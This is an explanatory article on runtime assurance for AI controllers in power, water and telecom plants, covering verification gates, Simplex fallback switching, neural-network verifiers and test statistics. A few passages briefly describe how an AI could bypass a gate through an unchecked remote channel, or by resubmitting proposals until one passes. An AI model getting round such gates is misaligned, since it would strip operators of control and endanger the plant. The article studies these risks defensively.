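# Verification gates and non-AI fallback controllers for AI in critical infrastructure

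## What the gate, the AI controller and the fallback each do

A verification gate sits between an AI system and a plant's equipment, and admits, changes or rejects each control action the AI proposes. A fallback controller is a simpler, deterministic program without AI that takes over when the gate rejects an action or when nobody has verified the AI. Engineers combine the two so that a power grid, water works or telecom network can benefit from an AI controller, a learned component whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Papers also call the AI controller the advanced controller, the primary controller or the generator. The wider practice of monitoring an untrusted controller in operation and overriding it when necessary is called runtime assurance.

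### Control loops and safety systems

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and computes a command. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again.

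The on-site controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a fixed program of logic, timing and feedback rules. Supervisory control sits above the PLCs. In a water network or an electricity grid, this is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A control centre collects readings from scattered sites, shows them to human operators and sends back commands, including new setpoints. It may poll its field devices every 5 or every 60 seconds. The loops are nested, with a slow supervisory loop setting the target for a fast local loop. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

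Operators often cannot stop and restart a plant without affecting production, and they plan outages days or weeks ahead. Rebooting a misbehaving controller is therefore seldom acceptable, and something else has to take over while the process runs. Plants also have a tradition of reducing automation in stages, to which a non-AI fallback adds one more. NIST recommends designs that can move from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to manual operation. Many field devices already hold enough local programming to act without instructions from the control centre.

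Hazardous processes have a further layer, the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shutdown valves. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure in one would not disable the other, although some modern products combine them. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires nuclear plants to keep their safety systems completely separate from their control systems, and similar rules are common in other countries.

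A fallback controller keeps the plant running, perhaps less efficiently, while a safety instrumented system typically shuts it down by closing the fuel valve or tripping the turbine. A well-designed plant with an AI controller would have both, and would need the shutdown only if the gate or the fallback failed, or if something broke that no controller could compensate for.

### The path of one decision

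Suppose a water company must keep the water in a storage tank between 2 and 5 metres deep. An AI controller runs the supply pump and tries to run it when electricity is cheap. The fallback is a simple rule that runs the pump whenever the water is below 2.5 metres. In the early evening, demand lowers the level by 0.3 metres every 15 minutes unless the pump is on, which holds the level steady.

The measurements show a tank level of 2.6 metres. The AI controller proposes leaving the pump off for the next fifteen minutes because the electricity price will soon fall. The gate calculates that the level would drop to 2.3 metres and that the fallback could hold it there, so it admits the proposal. On another evening, the AI controller makes the same proposal when the level is 2.2 metres. The level is still within limits, but it would fall to 1.9 metres in fifteen minutes, so the gate rejects the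 proposal and sends the pump the fallback's command to run. The gate checks both that the plant is within its limits now and that the fallback could still keep it within them after the proposed action.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from aerospace control, puts this into compact notation. The state of the plant is *x*, and the desired input, which comes from the AI controller, is *u*<sub>des</sub>. The assurance mechanism is a function that turns the pair (*x*, *u*<sub>des</sub>) into *u*<sub>act</sub>, the input that reaches the plant. It must first keep the state within the safety constraints and, subject to that, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>. With an on-off pump, the gate can only choose between the AI's command and the fallback's. With a variable-speed pump, it could modify the AI's command,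 raising the speed from zero to the lowest value that keeps the tank within its safety constraints.

The gate and fallback can protect the plant only if the AI cannot bypass them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper still in draft, states this requirement as a "no-bypass" rule: the plant executes a proposal only if it belongs to the set that the gate has certified, the fallback engages otherwise, and the AI has no other channel to the actuator. In a real plant, the other channel could be an ordinary vendor remote connection through which the AI software can also write to the PLC. While that connection is open, the AI can send the PLC commands that the gate has not certified.

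### Two meanings of "verified AI"

A rule that the plant must revert to non-AI control "unless the AI is verified" could mean that the AI component must be verified before it is connected, or that each decision must be verified before it is executed.

Verification of the component takes place before operation and again whenever the component changes, and a result can remain valid for months. The evidence concerns the software itself: tests on a replica of the plant, analysis of the model, and a record of the conditions its makers designed it for. Hobbs and colleagues define verification in this sense as determining whether a system meets its requirements, and distinguish it from validation, which means determining whether those were the right requirements for the user.

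Whether a proposed command is safe has to be decided in every control cycle, based on the state of the plant, such as the level in the tank and the load on the line, and on what the command would do in that state. The answer applies only to that command. The controller's test record is not enough to decide it, because an AI controller with an excellent record can still propose something unsafe, such as leaving the pump off when the tank level is 2.2 metres, and an untested controller can propose something harmless.

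In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a preprint review, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe mobile networks in which several AI functions act on the same infrastructure. One function may use more resources to raise throughput while another removes resources to save energy. Each may have passed its own tests and made a reasonable decision, yet together they degrade the service. Belter and Głąbowski therefore want assurance to move from validating components towards keeping decisions valid as conditions change. They also warn that a digital twin, a live simulation of the network, can predict what an action will do, but a separate mechanism has to decide whether the action may go ahead under present conditions.

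An operator can use either check alone. Testing a model thoroughly, signing it off and letting it run checks only the component, and leaves the plant exposed to whatever the tests did not include. Checking only the system as a whole is an approach older than machine learning. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump as a whole must stay safe whatever the patient does.

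Some designs validate the AI controller before use and also check its actions at run time. In *GURU*, a preprint from their own company, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-agent system for engineering and operations. Its developers validate and register each learned agent before use, and a rules engine then checks every consequential action against hard limits before it executes. Validation is useful even with a gate in place because a gate in front of a poor AI controller may keep the plant safe, but it will reject so many proposals that the fallback runs the plant most of the time and the operator gets little use from the AI it paid for.

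### Why the safety argument rests on the gate and the fallback

Developers often retrain learned controllers on new data, adjust them, or replace them with better models. OT equipment, by contrast, commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years and may need revalidation after a software update. If the plant's safety case depended on the AI controller, it would need another review with every new version.

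The gated design is attractive because it could avoid this. The safety argument covers the gate, the fallback and the switch between them, and assumes the AI controller might output anything. Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving safety therefore becomes no harder as the AI grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the AI. The proof is also smaller because it can leave out everything the AI is meant to optimise.

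Sha illustrates the logic with a sorting program that has two routines, a slow one that has been formally proven correct and a fast one that has not. The designer lets the fast routine rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. If the fast routine finishes before a timer runs out and a check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever fast routine is used, and Sha notes that the fast routine could even be a person sorting by hand.

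Physical control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha proposes executing a command of unknown quality as long as the resulting state stays within the range the simple controller can handle. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

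The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) as a way to introduce new control software while the system is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha, a co-author, developed the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

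This arrangement has worked outside the laboratory, with a human in the place of the AI. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not need to verify the pilot for the system to work. Hobbs and colleagues, who recount the case, caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. Wan and colleagues prove that a gate can also lose its promised independence from the AI if it tests proposals one by one, with a small error rate for each, and the AI can keep submitting alternatives until one gets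 through.

### Four jobs for an AI in a plant

How much a gate has to do depends on the job the AI holds.

**AI that advises** changes nothing by itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the GridOptions tool as one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room. It offers operators a set of plans for relieving congestion, and they keep full control, so the human is the gate. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes power-system AI that does more of the work: it interprets an operator's intent, selects tools and works through several steps of an engineering task. Human approval may be a weaker check on such a system, because a dispatcher who approves the final result may have examined very little of the work behind it.

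**AI that adjusts setpoints** chooses the target and leaves conventional controllers to reach it. The plainest example is building climate control, where *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) places reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, at the level of the thermostat setting. In infrastructure, the nearest equivalent is the open radio access network, where small applications, some of them AI-driven, change a mobile network's parameters. Belter and Głąbowski report that these applications can conflict, and that existing remedies mostly follow fixed rules, in some cases rolling a configuration back after performance has dropped. A gate would have to catch a bad setting before it takes effect, but it would have time to do so because the local control loops keep working in the meantime.

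**AI that drives actuators** commands the equipment directly. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a small-scale example, a learned policy that controls heating and cooling valves every five minutes, in a setup it labels as proposed and simulated. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a trial on a real industrial energy system, where a learned agent ran energy storage and combined heat and power units. Over 90 simulated days, the agent cost less than the existing rule-based controller, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real system, it cost slightly more, at 8.6 against 8.3 cents, and was much worse on security of supply, scoring 3.5 kelvin against 1.1, where lower is better. Three days is too short to establish which controller is better, but the trial does show that success in a calibrated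 simulation is weak evidence of performance on the real plant. It also shows that falling back to the rule-based controller, the obvious candidate, may sacrifice little performance.

**AI that performs a safety function** is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specified hazard arises. (The EU AI Act's term "safety component" has its own legal scope.) Examples are scarce. The closest is in joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, which lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks of small predictive models that run on some modern PLCs. The agencies name no plant that does this, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. A gate is poorly suited to this kind of AI because the dangerous error is often an omission. If the model fails to call for a shutdown, a gate that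 only examines commands has nothing to reject, so a separate non-AI trip must monitor the plant independently.

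## Verifying an AI component before it is connected

A vendor who calls an AI controller "verified" may mean that the plant received the file exactly as the developers released it, that someone has proved how the controller behaves over a stated range of inputs, or that the controller has passed enough tests to bound its failure rate. An operator can have evidence for any one of these without having it for the others.

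### Signatures, proofs and test records

A neural network consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a cryptographic hash, and signs it with a private key so that customers can confirm which file they have. Before loading the file, the plant recomputes the hash and checks the signature. Altering a single weight changes the hash, so the check catches tampering, a damaged download or the wrong version.

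A signature check does not test how the controller behaves. A badly trained network can carry a valid signature, and so can one whose training data an attacker corrupted before the developer signed it. The check also misses anything outside the signed file. If a separate program converts the sensor readings and someone changes its units from metres to feet, the network will receive incorrect values while its signature remains valid.

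A proof of behaviour covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. For the water tank with limits of 2 and 5 metres, engineers might prove that the network switches the pump on at every level from 2 to 2.3 metres, for any electricity price in the usual range. The proof would not cover a price outside that range, or help if a faulty sensor read 3 metres when the tank held 2.1. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that proven properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. Their paper, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, is a research agenda still in manuscript.

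Testing puts an upper bound on how often the controller fails under conditions like those of the tests. It does not require access to the weights, so it can be used on systems far too large to prove much about. The results do not show which inputs cause the remaining failures or how much damage one of those failures would do.

### How a proof proceeds

Verification means proving that, for every input *x* in a set *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in *F*, the set of outputs that engineers accept. *X* is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

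Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The most common function in this work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The verifier, a program that constructs the proof, uses the limits on the inputs to compute limits on the first layer of neurons, then uses those to compute limits on the second, and so on to the output. If the output limits lie inside *F*, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the network may still be safe, because the computed limits can be wider than the true range, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

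A network with two neurons shows where the excess width comes from. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1, and let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

Suppose the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The property holds because the second term is zero when *x* is at most 0.5, so *y* = *x*, and when *x* is larger, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of *y* is therefore [0, 0.5].

The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic. The first term lies in [0, 1]. The quantity *x* − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the second term lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the largest second term from the smallest first term gives a lower bound of −0.5, and subtracting the smallest second term from the largest first term gives an upper bound of 1. This range is too wide to prove the property. To reach −0.5, *x* would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because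 it bounds each term separately, even though both contain the same *x*.

To remove the error fully, the verifier has to split the inputs at 0.5 and also keep each neuron as a linear expression in *x*. With splitting alone, interval arithmetic on the upper half gives [0.5, 1] for the first term and [0, 0.5] for the second, so [0, 1] for *y*. With linear expressions as well, *y* = *x* on the lower half, with range [0, 0.5], and the two *x* terms cancel on the upper half to leave exactly 0.5. Together the halves give the true range, so the property holds.

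Any neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, and *k* such neurons can produce up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. Verifiers postpone splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In the example, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies between the lines *x* − 0.5 and 0.5*x*. Substituting those lines gives 0.5*x* ≤ *y* ≤ 0.5, which is again the true range, without a split. The choice of line matters, because zero is also a valid lower line but would raise the upper limit on *y* to 1.

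*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used family of methods that builds on this idea. CROWN draws the lines by a fixed rule, α-CROWN searches for better slopes, and β-CROWN adds the splitting. An older approach turns the network into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each uncertain ReLU. It gives exact answers but is too slow for large networks.

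A run can end in a proof, a counterexample or neither. If the property had been that *y* never exceeds 0.4, the verifier could have returned *x* = 0.5 as an input that breaks it. When the limits are too loose and time runs out, the result is "unknown". A plant should treat an unknown result as a failure to verify, even though the network may be safe.

### What the tools can handle

The field's traditional benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues published the Reluplex verifier in 2017, checking ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the field's 2026 annual competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within the 116-second limit.

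*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), ranked seven tools and covered 16 main-track benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both competitions. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (about 94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

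The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier, but only 123 of 200 on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and 38 of 60 on a set of image classifiers chosen to be hard. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, the kinds of function the network uses and how its developers trained it. These results do not cover the large language models that some vendors now propose for control rooms. Zheng and colleagues see severe problems in applying formal verification directly to such models, because of their scale and because nobody can write down what correct behaviour would be.

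The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition made at least one error, either returning an incorrect result or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one error. The worst tool, which made 955, had a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any rival, and lost no points. But the benchmark's designers had removed most problems that had counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT had made ten errors elsewhere. The runner-up overall, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

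An operator could rely less on any one verifier by running two that use different methods. A better remedy would be for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but the processor that runs it rounds every result. An output proven to stay just below a limit could therefore slightly exceed it on the plant's hardware. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

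Most of these problems also concern a single output for a single input, whereas a controller acts repeatedly on a plant whose state changes in response. To prove that the tank never runs low, the verifier needs a description of how the water level changes as well as the neural network. One benchmark, cersyve, combines the controller, the safety limits and the plant's dynamics into one neural network. The verifier must then determine whether a plant that starts in a certain set of states always stays in that set. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the plants had between two and six state variables, far fewer than a regional water network.

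Developers can also search for such a proof during training. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a loop in which a learner proposes a controller together with a stability certificate, and a solver looks for a state that violates the certificate. If the solver finds one, it returns that state to the learner. This is needed because training uses a finite number of samples, while stability must also hold at every point between them.

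### Verified networks for power grids

Researchers have done more of this work on power systems than on most other infrastructure. Grid operators repeatedly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. Conventional solvers are slow, and a neural network can learn to approximate their answers.

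The competition includes a benchmark of nine such networks, with between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters. Each problem starts from a demand pattern with a known safe solution and varies the demand around it. The task is to determine whether the network's answer could violate power balance, line limits, generator limits or voltage limits by more than a tolerance. The winner settled 68 of the 69 problems, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. This result is impressive, but the question is narrow. The proofs allow violations up to the tolerance, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

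Giraud and colleagues trained networks for simulated grids of 57 to 793 buses, the junctions where lines, loads and generators meet. Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. During training they penalised both the violations on individual training examples and the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out across the whole range of demand. Afterwards they used α,β-CROWN with a binary search to find a guaranteed ceiling on each violation, lowering the proposed ceiling when the verifier proved it and raising it when the verifier failed to.

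Of the two designs tested, one uses a neural network to predict generator settings and a conventional power-flow solver to work out the rest of the grid. It ran 40 to 140 times faster than full optimisation, but the verifier could not analyse the solver's calculations, so the proofs cover only the generators' own limits. The other design uses a network to predict the voltage at every bus. It was at least 6,780 times faster, and the verifier could check all the operating limits, but its predictions did not balance supply and demand exactly.

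Their claim to have verified all operational constraints means that they proved an upper limit on every violation, which is weaker than proving that none occurs. For the generator-setting networks, the new training reduced the worst possible generator-voltage violation to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 per unit, a tenth of the nominal voltage, on the others. Grids commonly keep voltages within 5 or 10 per cent of nominal, so a violation of 0.1 per unit would be serious. An operator could not connect such a network based on the proof alone, but would know how large an error the gate and fallback must handle.

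The ceilings were higher than the worst violations in a test set of 5,000 examples. Part of the difference comes from larger violations that the test set missed, because random samples rarely include the worst combination of loads. The proof may also overestimate the worst case, since the method keeps a higher ceiling whenever the verifier runs out of time.

### How many tests are enough

Where a proof is out of reach, engineers can estimate the failure rate from trials. Suppose the controller fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

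(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, a run that long without failures would be less than 5 per cent likely. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

An AI controller that decides every fifteen minutes takes about 312 days to make 30,000 decisions. Even then the result is modest, because at some 35,000 decisions a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean three or four unsafe proposals annually. That may be tolerable, but only with a sound gate in front of the equipment. Assessors often demand much lower rates for safety functions.

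The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the controller will work. A year of plant operation may satisfy neither assumption. Ninety-six decisions on one mild day are closer to one trial than to 96, because the weather, the demand and the state of the equipment hardly vary. Over the year, conditions change as pumps wear, customers install solar panels and a new tariff moves demand to a different hour. Trials from before such a change do not represent the plant as it is now. A calm year also lacks the drought or storm in which a mistake would matter most.

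Engineers can run 30,000 simulated trials overnight and include as many storms as they want, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. In the industrial energy trial described earlier, the learned controller's advantage in simulation did not carry over to the real system.

Another problem is that a controller retrained after each failure and given the same tests again will eventually pass them, so passing is weak evidence that it will work in other situations. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure that partly avoids this. Neural networks learn local conditions that are meant to ensure a stable grid. The developers search a validation set for counterexamples, which are operating points that meet the conditions but are unstable, then add them to the training data and retrain. When they find no more, they test the conditions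 on a separate, much larger set. This gives an estimate of how often the conditions are correct, and its reliability depends on the size of that last set and how well it represents the real grid.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from the network to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the water tank, the world model would cover pump flow, demand and sensor error. The specification might require the level to stay between 2 and 5 metres for a year with a probability of at least 99.99 per cent.

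The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to develop the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argues that tests alone are inadequate because they cover a finite list of situations, and passing them gives little confidence about any others. He proposes a "gatekeeper", which is a larger undertaking than the gate that checks commands in a plant. AI systems would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would then check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them.

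The 2024 plan had separate strands for modelling tools, machine learning and applications. Candidate demonstrations included balancing electricity grids and allocating capacity in 5G networks. The machine-learning strand aimed to show, in simulation, that a controller with proven limits on risk could outperform uncertified ones, while the applications strand aimed at a working deployment in a real organisation. The revised thesis also expanded the acceptable evidence beyond strict bounds to include probability estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided that their training included deliberate attempts to find errors. Some results described as "guaranteed" safety could therefore be weaker than a proof.

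Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern models, not the physical world. A proof about the tank follows from equations for flow and demand. If a contractor leaves a valve half closed or a main bursts, the tank can run dry even though the proof is still mathematically correct. The same gap appears in one of the competition's benchmarks, which requires proofs that a controller keeps a drone stable. The drone in those proofs is a second neural network, trained to approximate the motion of a real one.

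Proponents accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and they respond by proposing how to build that model. Dalrymple wants it in a form that human experts can read and audit. It can allow for many starting conditions and for uncertainty about what follows, so it need not predict a single future. The model of the tank could include a half-closed valve, any demand up to the capacity of the pipes and a sensor error of ten centimetres, and the proof would then have to cover them all. Proponents can add that tests also depend on assumptions about the world, which testers usually don't write down.

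The reply is convincing for hazards that engineers already know how to describe. Tanks, pumps and power lines obey well-understood physics, and operators keep records of how this equipment fails. The reply is much less convincing when the list of possible causes has no obvious end, as with a cyberattack or a maintenance error nobody has made before. Adding more of these causes to the model also has a drawback, because a controller that must be provably safe under every imaginable fault may be allowed to do very little. For critical infrastructure, this is a reason to prove narrow claims about physical limits and, for everything else, to keep protection that does not depend on the world model.

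### When a component stops being verified

Verification applies to a particular network in a particular plant, and either can change. The following events should end a component's verified status, at least until someone reviews the evidence.

| Event | Signature | Proof | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Fails until the developer signs the new file | Void; the verifier must run again on the new weights | Void; the count restarts at zero |
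| New or recalibrated sensor | Still valid | Needs review, because the same reading may now mean something different | Trials may no longer be representative |
| Changed equipment, such as a larger pump or a new line | Still valid | Void where it relied on a model of the old equipment | Trials may no longer be representative |
| New processor or software library | Still valid for the weights | Needs review near the limits, because rounding may differ | Needs a comparison with earlier outputs |
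| Input outside the verified set | Still valid | Does not cover this decision | Probably does not cover it |

Only retraining invalidates the signature, so a control-room display that relies on it will still show "verified" after a new pump has invalidated the proof. Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers record the assumptions behind each learned component, such as sensor quality and operating conditions, and keep that record under version control with the model and its training data. They also want a component to report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, rather than pass on a doubtful output.

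An input outside the verified set is the easiest of these events to detect automatically. A few lines of code can check each reading against its permitted range before the AI controller acts, and switch to the fallback if any reading is outside it. In the grids that Giraud and colleagues studied, loads varied between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal, so a load of 105 per cent would trigger the fallback. The AI controller loses its verified status only until the load drops back into range, and can then resume control.

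Range checks work less well for a component that has only a test record, because each sensor's reading can be normal even though that combination of readings never occurred in testing. A proof over a box avoids this problem because it covers every combination of values inside the box.

Power grid operators may switch lines in and out daily, for maintenance or after faults. The proofs by Giraud and colleagues that cover line flows include a matrix describing how the lines connect, so a proof completed before a line is opened does not cover the grid afterward. An operator could verify the AI component in advance for each planned layout and leave the fallback in control in any other layout.

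## Checking each AI decision while the plant runs

The gate may have only milliseconds to check each command from the AI controller, and it must leave the fallback controller enough time to act. Much of the design work is deciding how early the gate should intervene.

### Three sets of plant states

The safe set contains all plant states that break no safety limit. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the fallback can keep the plant inside the safe set. The trigger set is smaller still. The gate leaves the AI controller in charge while the plant is in the trigger set and hands control to the fallback when the plant leaves it.

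Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint about mobile networks, warns that engineers commonly confuse the recoverable set with the safe set. A plant can be within all its limits and still be beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. (Their terms differ slightly: they call the larger set the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for states that will stay within the limits.)

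Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres. The level rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute, the verification gate runs once a minute, and the fallback needs two minutes to close the inlet.

| Set | Water level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | Up to 10 m | Above this, the tank overflows |
| Recoverable set | Up to 9 m | The level can rise 1 m while the fallback closes the inlet |
| Trigger set | Up to 8.5 m | The level can rise another 0.5 m before the gate's next decision |

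In the worst case, the level is exactly 8.5 metres when the gate checks it, and the AI stays in control. A minute later the level is 9 metres and the gate calls the fallback, which finishes closing the inlet just as the water reaches 10 metres. If the gate switched only at 10 metres, water would flow in for two more minutes and up to a metre of it would spill. A threshold of 9 metres is also too high, because at 8.9 metres the AI would keep control for another minute, the level could reach 9.4, and the tank would overflow while the inlet was closing.

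If the sensor can err by 0.2 metres, a reading of 8.5 could mean a true level of 8.7. The highest reading at which the AI may keep control is therefore

10 − 0.5 × (2 + 1) − 0.2 = 8.3 metres.

Delays in the gate itself use up more of the margin. Belter and Głąbowski express the constraint as a time budget:

*T*<sub>decision</sub> + *T*<sub>assurance</sub> + *T*<sub>enforcement</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>control</sub>.

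Producing, checking and delivering a command must all fit within one control cycle, so a fast loop leaves time for only a few checks. In the tank, an extra 30 seconds between measurement and command would lower the limit by another 0.25 metres. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a preprint on AI agents that share a mobile network, reports measurements of such a delay. Writing a decision into a running base station took a median of 265 milliseconds over 750 trials, while the gate's own calculation took negligible time. The agents acted every five seconds and observation took about one more, so the researchers estimated the total loop delay at about seven seconds. They set the minimum time between changes to eight seconds, and their software will not start a run if that time is shorter than the estimated delay.

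The 8.5-metre limit assumes the AI's next command will be the worst possible one. A gate that also examines the proposed command can be less strict. If the level is 8.7 metres and the AI proposes throttling the inlet so that the water rises by only 0.2 metres in the next minute, the level will reach 8.9 metres, which is still recoverable. The gate can allow that command, but its safety then depends on the valve working correctly. If the valve sticks fully open, the level will reach 9.2 metres and the fallback will be too late.

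*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to build the check. The gate can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state could change in one step, as with the 8.5-metre limit. It can simulate one step of the plant with the proposed command. Or, where the plant's response is uncertain, it can compute every state the plant might reach in one step and reject the command if any is unrecoverable.

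### Simplex switching

The Simplex architecture gives control of the whole plant to either the AI controller or the fallback. In every control period, the AI proposes a command and the gate predicts its effects. If the command could take the plant into an unsafe state during the period, or into an unrecoverable state by the end of it, the gate switches to the fallback. Otherwise, the gate passes the command through unchanged.

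To do this, the gate needs a description of the recoverable set. For a simple machine, engineers can work out the set by hand. Phan and colleagues give the example of a ground robot whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The robot stops from speed *v* in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is its maximum deceleration, so it is recoverable while that distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

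Power networks rarely have such a convenient formula. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier certificate, which is a function *h* of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. With the fallback in control, *h* must also satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + σ(*h*) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. If *h* falls to zero, the inequality requires its rate of change to be zero or positive, so *h* cannot become negative. A plant that starts with a positive *h* therefore stays safe under the fallback. The states with positive *h* all belong to the recoverable set, though they may not make up the whole of it.

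The gate then estimates the value of *h* at the end of the next control period if the plant executes the AI's command *u*. It extrapolates from the present value of *h* and its rates of change, using a Taylor series, and subtracts λ(*u*), the largest error that the extrapolation could contain. Writing the estimate as *ĥ*(*x*, *u*), the gate switches to the fallback when

*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − λ(*u*) ≤ 0.

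It also switches when the plant is close enough to the edge of its operating range to cross it within one period, because the error limit holds only inside that range. Damare and colleagues prove that, with this switching, a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe whatever the AI proposes. The calculation is quick because the hard part, finding *h* and the largest error, is done before operation.

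The proof depends on a verified fallback, an accurate model of the plant and a gate that finishes on time. It also assumes that the gate can observe the full state. Phan and colleagues note that engineers can often reconstruct missing parts of the state from past measurements, but that doing so is prone to error.

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control after a switch. Later versions return control to the AI, usually under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away, so that control does not keep switching back and forth. In the tank, a return threshold of 7.5 metres would give the AI at least two minutes before the level could pass 8.5 metres again.

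### Black-box Simplex

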